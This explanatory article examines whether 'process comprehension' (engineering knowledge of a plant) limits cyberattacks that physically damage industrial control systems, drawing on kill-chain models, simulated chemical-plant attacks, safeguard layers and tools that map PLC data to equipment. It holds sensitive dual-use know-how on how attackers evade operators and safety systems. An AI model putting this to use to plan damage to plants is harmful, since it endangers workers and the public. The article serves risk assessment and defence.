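# Process comprehension as the bottleneck for cyberattacks that cause physical damage

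## What is process comprehension, and what is claimed about it?

Process comprehension is an understanding of the physical and computational parts of an industrial plant that keep its process running safely. The term comes from research on cyberattacks against factories, refineries, water works and power grids. The argument is that an attacker who breaks into a plant's computers can often disturb it, but cannot reliably cause physical damage without also knowing how the chemistry or machinery behaves, how the controls react, and how far the process can drift before something fails. On this view, the bottleneck is engineering knowledge, which is scarcer than skill at breaking into networks. If this is right, an AI model that only helps people get into networks adds little to the risk of physical damage, while one that supplies the missing engineering knowledge could add a great deal.

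### The parts of a control system

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run physical equipment, unlike office IT, which handles email and invoices. Within OT, an industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens and servers that run an industrial process. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures something physical, such as the pressure in a pipe, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, pump, breaker or motor, makes the correction, the pressure changes, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes milliseconds to minutes. One loop often supplies the set point for another, so a disturbance in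 one loop can spread to others.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. Staff watch and adjust the process on an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI). A database called the data historian stores past readings and commands. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) gives the example of a gas pipeline, where the PLC can make the pumps push more gas when the sensors register low pressure. It also notes that two factories making the same product may have very different control systems, because their floor layouts, regulations and equipment makers differ.

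Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller with its own sensors and means of acting on the plant. It shuts the process down when a measurement leaves its safe range. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Engineers have traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a fault in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate. Separation does not always keep attackers out; in the Triton case of 2017, they reached the safety controllers.

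OT and office IT differ most in their owners' priorities. Office IT owners worry first about the confidentiality and integrity of their data, and can usually tolerate a reboot. Plant operators put human safety first and the process second. A reboot may be unacceptable in a plant, and engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead. OT components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office equipment, and software updates have to wait for thorough testing. OT equipment therefore tends to be old and slow to patch, which helps intruders. But the effect of a command depends on the physical process. NIST notes that predicting such effects often requires OT experts to consult experts in the particular physical domain; few intruders have access to either kind of expert.

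### "Both easy and impossible"

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) coined the term in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, while trying to explain why people in the field had described attacks on industrial control systems as "both easy and impossible". There was good reason to call them easy, because many industrial devices and protocols lack basic security mechanisms, and much research had left the impression that almost anyone could attack them.

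Green and colleagues answer that the two descriptions fit different attacks. Opportunistic disruption takes little skill. Changing a process in a chosen way without its operators noticing takes process comprehension, which they define as an understanding of the features and parts of a system that let it provide its service safely. The service might be water treatment, and the understanding covers all the relevant physical and computational attributes. Concealment is a large part of the difficulty. An intruder on an office network can delete log files, but deleting files doesn't hide a malfunctioning plant, so the attacker has to know what the operators see and how they would respond. Green and colleagues add that this knowledge is hard to get from public sources, that people mostly build it through hands-on work in real facilities, and that an attacker must acquire it afresh for each site.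 Without it, they conclude, an attacker is unlikely to achieve more than obvious and immediately detectable disruption.

Green and colleagues argued this from a small testbed of their own. Their claim is narrower than later retellings suggest, because it covers only targeted, concealed manipulation. A crude, obvious attack could still break a machine if the damage happens before anybody can react, and Green and colleagues say that attackers who want an instantaneous effect do not need to hide.

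The term has also come to be used more loosely. Cary and Cebul describe it as industry jargon for a nearly complete understanding of the target system. SANS, a security training organisation, applies it to KAMACITE, a hacking group that had moved on from listing a plant's devices to tracing how commands travel and affect equipment. That requires much less understanding, so a claim that a group has "achieved process comprehension" could refer to either level of knowledge.

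### The two stages of an industrial attack

The standard account of how such attacks unfold is older than the term "process comprehension". In military usage, a kill chain is the ordered series of steps an attack must complete. Analysts at Lockheed Martin adapted the idea to computer intrusions in 2011. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) extended it to industrial targets by splitting it into two stages.

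In Stage 1, which resembles espionage, the attackers research the target, prepare a way in, break in, set up a lasting channel for sending commands, and then explore the network and steal data. In Stage 2, they use that data to build an attack suited to the particular plant, test it on similar or identical equipment, then deliver and run it. Most of the development happens away from the plant, so defenders seldom see it, and a long gap may separate the stages. Assante and Lee argue that an attack capable of significant damage to equipment requires intimate knowledge of the process, the engineering decisions behind the control system, and the safety system. They consider simple disruption much easier than deliberately manipulating the process.

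The two case studies differ in how far the attackers got. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, completed both stages. Havex, a spying tool, gathered information from thousands of sites over at least three years, but researchers had seen no Stage 2 activity from the people behind it. Havex is only weak evidence that access is more common than the ability to cause damage with it, because its operators may have wanted only to spy.

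Green and colleagues object that this model presents "Attack Development and Tuning" as a single stage, with little detail on how an attacker gets from reconnaissance to a working attack, what information the work requires, or where that information comes from. The objection is fair, because nearly all of the engineering problem falls within that stage, and an assessor who only ticked off phases would give it about the same weight as sending a deceptive email.

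### Four outcomes

Whether process knowledge is necessary depends on what the attacker is trying to bring about. Four outcomes need separate treatment:

- **Nuisance.** Staff lose a screen or find a setting changed, and may have to run things by hand for a while, but the process goes on.
- **Outage.** The process or the service stops, and staff can restart it without repairing anything. A trip belongs here.
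- **Equipment damage.** Something physical needs repair or replacement.
- **Harm to people.** Someone suffers injury, illness or death, inside the plant or outside it.

An attack can harm people without damaging equipment, so the list is not a strict progression. Contaminated water can make people ill even if every pump stays intact, and a long power cut can cause deaths.

Published sources often fail to distinguish between these. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, does usefully distinguish the "nuisance effects" that pro-Russia hacktivists mostly caused from the physical threats that some of their techniques could pose. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, defines physical consequences in its *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) to include production delays, outages, equipment damage, environmental disasters, injuries and deaths. It counted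 57 attacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, but that total doesn't show how many of them damaged equipment. Academic usage can mislead too. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) gives an emergency shutdown as its example of "process damage", although a shutdown may mean that the protections worked.

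### Three versions of the claim

People who call process comprehension the bottleneck may mean any of three things.

1. **Necessity:** nobody can cause physical damage through a plant's computers without knowledge of its process.
2. **Scarcity:** of everything an attacker needs, process knowledge is in the shortest supply.
3. **Barrier:** lack of process knowledge is what keeps most attackers from causing damage.

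None of these claims follows from another. Process knowledge could be necessary without being scarce, just as a fire needs oxygen but a would-be arsonist rarely lacks it. It could also be the scarcest ingredient and still not be what holds most attackers back, if most of them don't want to cause damage. Assante and Lee observe that espionage is often worth more to an attacker than destruction.

The claim that process comprehension is necessary is the boldest version and the easiest to refute, since one clear counterexample would be enough. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues challenge a similar claim. They accept that process comprehension is the main challenge for attackers, but argue that the field has overstated how much detail attackers need. They report that a rough map of a plant's control loops was enough to find ways to shut down a simulated chemical plant. This result concerns an outage,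 so it leaves open whether so little knowledge would be enough to destroy equipment.

The claim of scarcity rests mainly on expert judgement that preparing an industrial attack is hard and carrying it out is comparatively easy. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues attribute this view to a decade of research, but nobody has counted how many capable intruders lack the engineering knowledge or how many engineers lack the intrusion skills.

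The barrier version has some evidence from real attacks, but it is mixed. In December 2025 the FBI, CISA, NSA and their partners reported in *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* that these groups frequently misunderstand the processes they attack and cannot predict the results. Most often, victims temporarily lost sight of the process and had to intervene manually, and the attacks had not yet injured anyone. These findings match what the barrier version predicts. But the agencies also report physical damage in some instances, which is some evidence against the claim that process comprehension is necessary. The groups mainly want notoriety and attack whatever poorly protected devices they find, so it is hard to say how much more harm they would do if they understood the processes better.

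### "Bottleneck" as arithmetic

The word itself needs pinning down, not least because AI developers use it in their safety policies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote OpenAI's 2025 threshold for "High" cyber capability, which a model meets if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" in certain ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) defines a bottleneck as an attack stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. That is serviceable but loose, since every stage of a difficult attack might qualify. A simple product makes the idea sharper:

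P(damage) = P(access) × P(comprehension given access) × P(execution given both)

The chance that an attempted attack causes damage is the product of three chances: that the attacker gets in, that an attacker who is in comes to understand the process, and that an attacker with both access and understanding succeeds in carrying out the attack. Anterola and colleagues model attack chains this way and call the structure an AND-gate, because every step has to succeed. The chances can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

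The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the product behaves.

| Case | Access | Comprehension | Execution | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Better access | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Perfect access and execution | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Better comprehension | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

Raising access from 0.6 to 0.9 makes damage one and a half times as likely, while raising comprehension from 0.05 to 0.25 makes it five times as likely. Doubling any one factor would double the likelihood of damage, but comprehension has more room to grow. Access can rise by at most two thirds before it reaches 1, whereas comprehension can rise twentyfold. While comprehension stays at 0.05, no improvement in the other factors can raise the total above 0.05. That doesn't mean comprehension is easier to raise, and a tool that raised it only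 from 0.05 to 0.06 would increase the likelihood of damage less than one that raised access to 0.9.

The product also assumes the necessity version, in which damage is impossible without comprehension. If an attacker who gets in but does not understand the plant still has a 1 per cent chance of breaking something by luck, that adds 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0057, and the total rises from 0.015 to 0.0207. More than a quarter of the risk then comes from attackers who do not understand the plant, because they far outnumber those who do.

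Risk also depends on the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from four quantities: how many actors there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. If each attempt has a 0.015 probability of success, fifty independent attempts would give a 53 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are hardly independent. An attacker who misunderstood a plant last week probably still misunderstands it, and the operators may have closed the way in, but attackers can also learn from a failure.

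Finally, the factors can substitute for one another. Cary and Cebul contrast attackers who pursue full comprehension with those who use guesses and automated searching to make up for what they don't know, as the makers of the malware behind Ukraine's 2016 blackout did. Access can also lead to comprehension. Green and colleagues note that plant diagrams and configuration files often sit on conventional computers, where ordinary hacking tools can reach them. The table holds comprehension at 0.05 while access improves, so it probably understates the value of better access. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes a similar simplification by ignoring correlation between the stages.

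## Why does control of the equipment not by itself cause damage?

In most plants, an intruder who has reached the controllers and can open or close any valve still faces several obstacles to breaking a machine. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014) observe in *CPS* (short for "cyber-physical systems", meaning computers that run physical equipment) that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system". In *What You Always Wanted and Now Can*, a talk at a hackers' conference, Krotofil and Larsen (2015) say more specifically that damage stays limited unless the attacker can steer the process to the outcome they want.

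### Between a false command and a broken machine

Feedback control is the most immediate obstacle, because a control loop corrects for an intruder's interference just as it corrects for a cold day or a worn pump. Most industrial controllers calculate the correction with some version of one formula:

u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫e(t)dt + Kd × de(t)/dt

Here e is the error (the set point minus the measured value) and u is the signal to the actuator. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the weights Kp, Ki and Kd to suit the process. Krotofil (2023) notes in the doctoral thesis *Security of Cyber Physical Systems* that they usually set Kd to zero or nearly so, because noisy sensor readings disrupt the third term. If an intruder opens one valve slightly too far, a loop that controls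 a different valve will often compensate.

This protection has limits. Feedback depends on accurate measurements, and an intruder who can falsify them can make the controller push the process the wrong way. Engineers also tune each loop for the conditions they expect. Far outside those conditions, the response may be far out of proportion to the command, and neither the operators nor the attacker can easily predict it.

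Physical processes also take time to respond. Control engineers describe a response by its gain (how far the process moves for a given command), its dead time (how long it takes to start moving) and its time constant (how fast it moves after that). In Krotofil's example, changing a single bit can light the burner under a tank of water, but the water still takes hours to heat. The delay varies enormously between kinds of equipment, so it protects some plants well and others hardly at all. A chemical reactor may burst within minutes, while a motor may take hours to burn out and centrifuges may take days to destroy.

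Engineers also build pipes, vessels and machines with a safety margin beyond what normal operation demands, so a disturbance has to be large or long to do harm. Wear reduces that margin. In 2009 a turbine tore loose at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station, killing 75 people. Vibration had worn down the bolts that held it in place, and it was two months short of the 30-year working life its manufacturer had specified. No one could have told from the design documents alone how little margin was left.

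Operators staff the control room around the clock, and alarms alert them when a process drifts. They can then change a set point, work a valve by hand or send someone to look at the equipment. But their attention is limited. According to guidance that Krotofil cites, one or two alarms in ten minutes are manageable, and five or more are probably too many.

Other protections act without anyone's judgement. An interlock allows an action only under certain conditions, for example by preventing a pump from running when nothing is flowing. If the process drifts further, the safety instrumented system shuts it down. The last safeguards are mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring. This kind of valve has no network connection, so no computer can hold it shut. Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking the pocket book*, expect that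 an attacker who blindly tried to destroy a process by overheating a tank would probably only trigger the emergency shutdown and the relief valves.

Not every site has all of these protections. For *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate*, Fink and McKenzie (2019) interviewed staff who ran or defended building and laboratory systems, and heard about security assessors who scanned an office network without knowing that it was connected to OT. The scan set off the sprinklers in a server room and caused millions of dollars in damage. Nobody involved meant any harm or understood the building's controls. The equipment that did the damage was itself a safety device, and because water harms a running computer immediately, there was no gradual change for anyone to notice and correct.

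### An open tank of water

A small invented example shows how the protections work together. Water flows into an open tank through one valve and out through another. If h is the height of the water, then

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / area

The tank has a floor area of 10 m², and its inflow normally equals its outflow, so the water level stays constant. An intruder trying to wreck the tank opens the inlet valve further, so 0.5 m³ more water enters each minute than leaves. Spread over the floor area, the extra water raises the level by 5 cm a minute. Suppose an alarm sounds at 60 cm above the normal level, a trip shuts off the inflow at 1 m, and an overflow pipe wide enough for the extra water leaves the tank at 1.5 m.

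| Time after the command | Rise in level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 60 cm | The alarm sounds, and operators have 8 minutes before the trip |
| 20 minutes | 1 m | The trip shuts off the inflow |
| 30 minutes, if the trip fails | 1.5 m | Water runs out through the overflow pipe |

The trip shuts the process down, so the attack causes an outage instead of the intended damage. If the trip fails, the water stops rising at 1.5 m because it leaves through the pipe as fast as it arrives, and the attack only spills some water. Both safeguards work even if nobody notices the intrusion.

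That calculation leaves out feedback. Suppose that a level controller is working, and that it lets out an extra 1 m³ a minute for every metre the water stands above normal. Measuring h from the normal level, in metres, and t in minutes,

dh/dt = (0.5 − h) / 10, which gives h = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

The water rises about 32 cm in the first ten minutes, then more and more slowly towards 50 cm, where the extra outflow matches the extra inflow. It never reaches the alarm level. A controller that also used the accumulated error, the second term in the general formula, would bring the level back to normal.

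The outcome depends on the tank. With a floor area of 1 m² and no working level controller, the same command would raise the water by 50 cm a minute. The trip would act after two minutes, and operators would have 48 seconds between the alarm and the trip. If the tank held acid, a spill from the overflow pipe could injure somebody. An intruder who knows only how to move the valve can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

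Commands also have side effects. *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (Hau, Castellanos and Zhou, 2020) starts with a similar tank, with one pump to fill it and another to empty it, and tracks both the true value of each variable and the value that reaches the controller. In its example, an attacker reports a falsely low level to interrupt the outflow. The controller stops the outlet pump, but it also keeps the inlet pump running, and the tank overflows. The paper then models a water-treatment testbed in the same way. One of its measures is how long the plant can withstand a sustained attack before it reaches a critical state. For the invented tank above, that would be 20 or 30 minutes, depending on whether "critical" means the trip or the overflow.

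### Layer of protection analysis

Safety engineers have a standard way of judging whether such protections are enough. Layer of protection analysis starts from how often a triggering event happens, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's chance of failing when the plant needs it:

frequency of harm = frequency of event × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks open once in ten years, operators miss the alarm or respond too late one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The water then reaches the overflow pipe 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the owners consider that too often, they can add a layer of protection or make an existing one more reliable.

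Multiplying the figures like this assumes that the layers fail independently. Krotofil gives the example of an aircraft that can land on one of its two engines. If each engine fails once in 100,000 flights, and the failures have nothing to do with each other, both will fail on the same flight once in 10 billion. (The thesis prints one in a trillion, an arithmetical slip.)

The assumption does not hold against an intelligent attacker. Krotofil points out that someone who tampers with one device is likely to attack its backup too, and can choose each step based on what the last one revealed. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues had already complained in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011) that most efforts to protect control systems dealt with random or independent faults.

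In the tank example, the valve sticks by chance once in ten years, but an intruder opens it on purpose, so the useful figure becomes the chance per attempt that both the operators and the trip fail. If the two layers still fail independently, that chance is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the intrusion makes the trip fail in half the cases where the operators have failed, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is fifty times higher. An overflow pipe is worth having because it remains as reliable as before in either case.

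How badly the assumption fails depends on what the attacker knows. An intruder who doesn't know about the trip has no reason to interfere with it, so the usual figures for each layer are roughly right. An attacker who understands the process knows which layers matter and, with access to them, can make several less effective at once. Krotofil warns that safety systems have become more exposed as plants connected them to other systems to automate alarms and notifications.

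Hidden links between layers can cause accidents without any attacker. At the chemical company DuPont, an update to the maintenance software removed a reminder to replace a hose, and nobody reviewed the change for safety. The hose, which carried the poisonous gas phosgene, wore out and failed, and a worker died.

### Attacks on simulated chemical plants

Few plant owners would let researchers try to damage a working reactor, so most experiments use simulations. The most popular is the Tennessee Eastman process, published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It imitates a real plant but omits some details to protect trade secrets.

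Cárdenas and colleagues used a simplified version with a single reactor. Their attacker could falsify one sensor at a time, reporting any value within that sensor's range, and tried to push the pressure past its safe limit. The reactor started close to that limit because running it there costs least. Even so, for two of the three sensors, no false reading made the plant unsafe. False readings from the third did, but only after about 20 hours, and Cárdenas and colleagues note that operators might have time to notice something odd and act. Blocking a signal, which left the controller using the last value it had received, caused no dangerous pressure in 20 runs.

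The 2014 study by Krotofil and colleagues is less reassuring about blocked signals. They used the full model, which has 12 valves and 41 measurements, to test how much the timing of the attack matters, and averaged their results over 50 randomly varied runs. With the best possible timing for the attack, the plant ran for between less than an hour and more than 20 hours before a forced shutdown, depending on the sensor. For a few sensors, no attack of this kind made the plant unsafe.

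However, the best moment to attack is obvious only in hindsight. An attacker watching the readings must choose between acting now and waiting for a better chance that may never come. Krotofil and colleagues compare this to the "secretary problem", a puzzle in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and cannot return to anyone already rejected. The classic solution is to turn down roughly the first 37 per cent and then hire the first candidate better than all of them. In about 38 per cent of cases, simulated attackers who followed this rule ran out of time before finding a suitable moment. Those who watched for a shorter period before choosing failed less often but tended to pick worse moments.

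Krotofil and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the plant's current state will most likely cause a nuisance, while one who does may need only minutes. Their figures hold for only one control scheme, they add. The comparison with 2011 supports this, since the same sort of interference that looked harmless in the simplified reactor could shut down the full plant. Krotofil and colleagues measured shutdowns, which would have become accidents only if the safety systems had also failed.

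The second model plant makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. It is larger than the Tennessee Eastman model, with 26 adjustable quantities instead of 12. In 2015 Krotofil and colleagues set out to make the plant lose money over a long period without anyone suspecting an attack. They decided against breaking something important because staff would notice and quickly fix it.

The researchers had the whole model, but they still had problems that better network access would not have solved. In one place the documentation did not match the simulated plant. No instrument measured how much product was leaving the reactor, so an attacker could not directly check whether the attack was working. Some valves were unsuitable for a sustained attack because even a slight change drove the process to its limits within minutes or a few hours. In one run of about 12 hours, the plant lost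 product worth roughly $11,400. When the researchers dropped their rule against crossing operating limits, they could almost double the losses from sustained attacks, but in some cases the process shut down automatically.

The vinyl acetate process soon becomes unstable away from its normal state, whereas the Tennessee Eastman process tolerates much larger disturbances. Instability helps an attacker who would be content with an outage but hinders one who wants a particular, controlled effect. Success or failure in one plant is therefore a poor guide to the next. The simulations also favor attackers in some respects, because no operator steps in and the researchers could repeat a run as often as they liked.

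Some evidence suggests that knowledge makes less difference when the aim is gradual wear. Aftabi, Li and Sharkey (2024), in *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks*, modelled attackers trying to make equipment fail sooner without being detected. Their worst-case attacker, who planned the whole attack strategically, accelerated failure by almost 19 per cent compared with one who acted at random. That advantage is modest compared with the gap between a nuisance and a shutdown within minutes, though the two studies measured different things.

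### Five stages, four of them after access

Larsen set out the stages of an attack on a physical process in 2006, and Krotofil and colleagues later worked out what an attacker would have to do in each:

1. Access: getting into the plant's network, which is the stage closest to ordinary hacking.
2. Discovery: finding out how this particular plant is laid out and how it does its work.
3. Control: learning what each actuator does, how quickly, and with what side effects.
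4. Damage: choosing between possible damage scenarios and preparing one.
5. Cleanup: leading investigators to the wrong explanation.

Attackers may have to return to earlier stages several times. The scheme partly meets Green and colleagues' objection to the two-stage kill chain, because it divides up the engineering work that the kill chain put under a single heading.

Krotofil and colleagues regard discovery as the hardest and slowest stage, because the attacker has to reconstruct the layout of a particular plant. Two plants that use the same chemistry can still differ, because an engineer's choice of pump affects the size of the pipes and tanks, and those affect the control loops.

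The control stage is also difficult because no diagram is accurate enough to predict exactly how a disturbance will travel through a real plant. The attacker has to learn some of this from the running process by making small changes and watching what happens, and each experiment gives the defenders a chance to notice. Fink and McKenzie consider odd behaviour during discovery and control the most likely physical sign to reveal an attack before it does damage.

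Damage is the stage that hackers know least about, and engineers aren't naturally good at it either. Krotofil and colleagues describe a group of engineers who had to think of ways to attack a cookie factory and all suggested some version of adding too much salt. The real damage at a food factory came from clogged pipes, which staff could not clear and had to replace. Cleanup also takes knowledge of the process, because a broken machine or an unexplained fall in profits will bring an investigator, and the attacker needs the investigator to blame an operator or a worn part.

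These are expert judgements about how much effort each stage takes, and nobody has timed the stages across many attacks. Fink and McKenzie estimate that discovery and control may take months or years after the initial break-in. But gaining access can also be slow. Krotofil reports that the Triton attackers took 12 months to reach the systems they needed.

The effort an attacker needs after gaining access could also fall. Winnicki, Krotofil and Gollmann (2017) call learning a process's dynamics by hand "prohibitively laborious" and present a first attempt to automate part of the work. Plants may also be making discovery easier. Their engineering documents used to be scattered across many computers, so an intruder had to search each machine. Krotofil notes that newer software keeps them in one place, which would save an attacker much of that search.

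## What kinds of knowledge make up process comprehension?

An attacker in the discovery and control stages is looking for several kinds of knowledge at once. Textbooks contain some of it, engineers' computers hold more, and some becomes visible only while the plant is running. There is no standard list of the parts, but the sources of information that Green and colleagues examined in 2017 fall fairly naturally into six. For the open tank of water, they would be these:

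| Part | What the attacker would want to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| General engineering | How tanks, valves and level controllers usually behave | Public sources |
| Design of the site | How big this tank is and where its pipes lead | Site documents, some of them public |
| Mapping from data points to equipment | Which number in the controller is the water level | Engineers' files and, in part, the controllers |
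| Behaviour over time | How fast the water rises and how the controller reacts | Stored readings, and watching the plant run |
| Safeguards | Whether the tank has a trip or an overflow pipe, and whether they work | Site documents and controller programs; their present condition only on site |
| What operators would notice | Which alarm sounds and who walks past the tank | Screen files and written procedures; habits only from working there |

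### Public, on file or learned on site

General engineering knowledge is the easiest part to get, because universities teach it and manufacturers publish technical details of their pumps and valves. Green and colleagues treat it as the starting point, because someone who understands water treatment knows what else to look for at a particular waterworks. According to CSIAC, a US defence information centre, the NSA and CISA warned in September 2022 that designs for OT and control systems are publicly available. That warning is broad enough to cover both general knowledge, such as a published design for a type of controller, and knowledge of a site's design, such as a drawing of one particular refinery.

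The main record of a site's design is the piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing that shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments, with the type and size of each piece of equipment. An intruder can often find it on a conventional computer, but Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues think stealing it may be unnecessary, because the diagrams for many industrial systems are public, some of them in open repositories. If so, having to learn the site's design is a weaker barrier than Green and colleagues suggest, though neither group estimates how many plants have exposed their diagrams.

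A programmable logic controller (PLC) stores data in numbered memory locations, which engineers call points. Some points connect to a physical sensor or actuator, such as the one on an inlet valve, and others hold the result of a calculation. Engineers can give a point a readable name, called a tag, but they don't always do so. The stored values may also need converting, since a PLC might store a water level as 8,192, which the operator screen converts into metres. Green and colleagues describe working out how points, tags and physical equipment relate as one of the most time-consuming tasks an attacker faces.

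The historian's past readings are a good source for how the process behaves over time. Traffic on the control network adds current values and shows how often devices exchange them. But these records mostly describe normal operation, and an attacker who wants to break something needs to know what happens far outside it. A well-run plant has few records of such conditions, so the attacker must calculate what would happen, or experiment on the running plant and risk discovery.

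Information about safeguards is scattered. The controller's program contains the software safeguards, and electrical drawings often show the interlocks, but mechanical safeguards may appear in neither. A check valve, for instance, lets water flow in only one direction and needs no signal to do so. An attacker who reads only the controller's program could therefore plan to send water through a pipe in the direction the valve blocks. The piping diagram would show the valve, but not whether it has rusted.

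Finally, the operator screen's files show what staff can see, and written procedures describe when they inspect equipment in person. People outside the plant can also notice signs such as smoke or a strange taste in the water. During the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers tied up the phone lines of a call centre where customers could report problems. Green and colleagues cite this as an example of attackers using knowledge of an organisation's reporting procedures, knowledge that has little to do with electrical engineering.

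### A two-tank water rig

Green and colleagues worked through these problems on a rig at Lancaster University, a small-scale imitation of the equipment a utility would use. A PLC controlled the flow of water between two tanks. The rig also had a local operator screen, a data historian, and a separate unit that reported to a remote monitoring centre. The researchers acted as attackers with a modest goal: to move water from one tank into the other until the second tank flooded, without local or remote staff noticing. They did not address how an attacker would get into the network.

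They compared what an attacker could learn from each source:

| Source | What it offered | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Controller program, engineer's copy | The control logic, with titles and descriptions | Mechanical equipment |
| Controller program, copy from the PLC | The same logic | Descriptions and, in the worst case, any readable names |
| Operator screen | A picture of the process, and what staff can see and change | In the version on the screen itself, easy access to names and conversions |
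| Historian | Named points, and which readings matter to managers | The detail available from the operator screen |
| Network traffic | Live values and the devices that exchange them | What each value stands for |
| Piping diagram | The whole physical design, including mechanical parts | The controller's logic |

No single source contained all the necessary information. The clearest example is the difference between the two copies of the controller's program. In an invented example, the engineer's copy might contain a line that means "if tank 2 is below its limit and the system is in automatic mode, start pump 1". In the copy from the PLC, the same line might read "if location 14 is off and location 22 is on, turn on location 31". An attacker can follow the logic of the second version without knowing whether location 31 starts a pump or lights a lamp. To find out, they have to match the locations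 against another source, such as the operator screen's files or the piping diagram.

That was the worst case. When programmers use readable names, an attacker can recover them from the kind of PLC on the rig. The difficulty of the mapping therefore depends partly on the programmer's naming habits.

Other facts appeared in only some of the sources. The piping diagram showed that the rig had check valves, which could force the attacker to change the plan. It also showed an extra sensor on the first tank, wired directly to the remote monitoring unit. Since water leaving the first tank ended up in the second, this sensor's reading could have alerted remote staff to the flood. An attacker who knew the PLC and its operator screen well might still not have known about the sensor. Even every device file and the diagram together did not show how much misuse the equipment would tolerate or when staff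 would check it in person, so Green and colleagues looked to component specifications and written procedures.

The study is a worked example by people who already knew the rig, so it shows what information the task required but not how long an outsider would need to gather it. Much of the work also went into hiding the attack. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could have flooded the tank while ignoring the historian, the remote unit and most of what the operator screen displayed. However, a real waterworks has far more than two tanks, and each additional device adds more points to identify.

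The finding that attackers must combine sources is encouraging for defenders. Green and colleagues recommend restricting access to the records that link points to physical devices, because an attacker without them may be unable to interpret the other sources.

### How far can the need be reduced?

Several researchers have tried to show that an attacker could manage with less process comprehension. In each project, they mainly reduce the need for one part of it and assume the attacker already has other parts.

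Green and colleagues noted in 2017 that Stephen McLaughlin's work, including SABOT, a 2012 system he developed with Patrick McDaniel, could help an attacker discover how a controller's inputs and outputs map to things in the physical world. SABOT starts from a specification of the target, so somebody must already know roughly how such a plant works. Its analysis of the controller's program is partly automatic, but a person still has to design the attack.

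In *PCaaD* ("Process Comprehension at a Distance"), Green, Knowles and colleagues (2021) tried to learn enough for a targeted attack from the PLC alone, over a network, without disrupting the plant or attracting attention. Academics and practitioners had generally considered this impractical. Green and Krotofil had both worked on the 2017 study, which found that no single source was enough, so they were partly challenging their own conclusion.

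The work by Green and colleagues relies on programmers' common habit of reusing ready-made functions in plants of every kind. Manufacturers supply libraries of these functions for jobs such as counting, timing and regulating a temperature. An earlier study of two car assembly plants had found repeated use of library components. On a widely used but ageing series of Siemens controllers, Green's team could identify which library functions a PLC was running and what their data meant. The team could then read operating data and alter how a function behaved, and it built a prototype tool that automated the process. A previous project by Matan Dobrushin and Yoav Flint had also automated the analysis of control programs, but it required the attacker to obtain the engineers' files first.

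PCaaD works best on the manufacturer's own library, because an attacker has no advance description of code that a plant's engineers wrote themselves. An attacker who has seen such code once, however, could recognise it in the same organisation's other controllers. Siemens replied that the weakness came from a design decision of the 1990s and that its newer controllers have better protection. Those controllers will take time to replace the older series, which Siemens had committed to selling until 2023 and supporting for ten years after that. The researchers also found similarities in two other manufacturers' products, but had taken only an initial look at them.

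A more basic limit is that an attacker can recognise a function in the PLC without understanding the physical process. Recognising a counter reveals that the PLC is counting something, but not whether it is counting litres of water or bottles of shampoo. Similarly, recognising a standard control function may reveal which number is the set point, but not what would happen to the equipment if the set point changed. Green and colleagues conclude that sophisticated, targeted attacks are feasible with no prior knowledge of the PLC's configuration or logic. They showed that an attacker can change a chosen function in an unfamiliar controller, but not that the attacker could predict the physical result, which their 2017 definition would require. PCaaD supplies a substantial part of the mapping, but very little about mechanical safeguards or the limits of the equipment.

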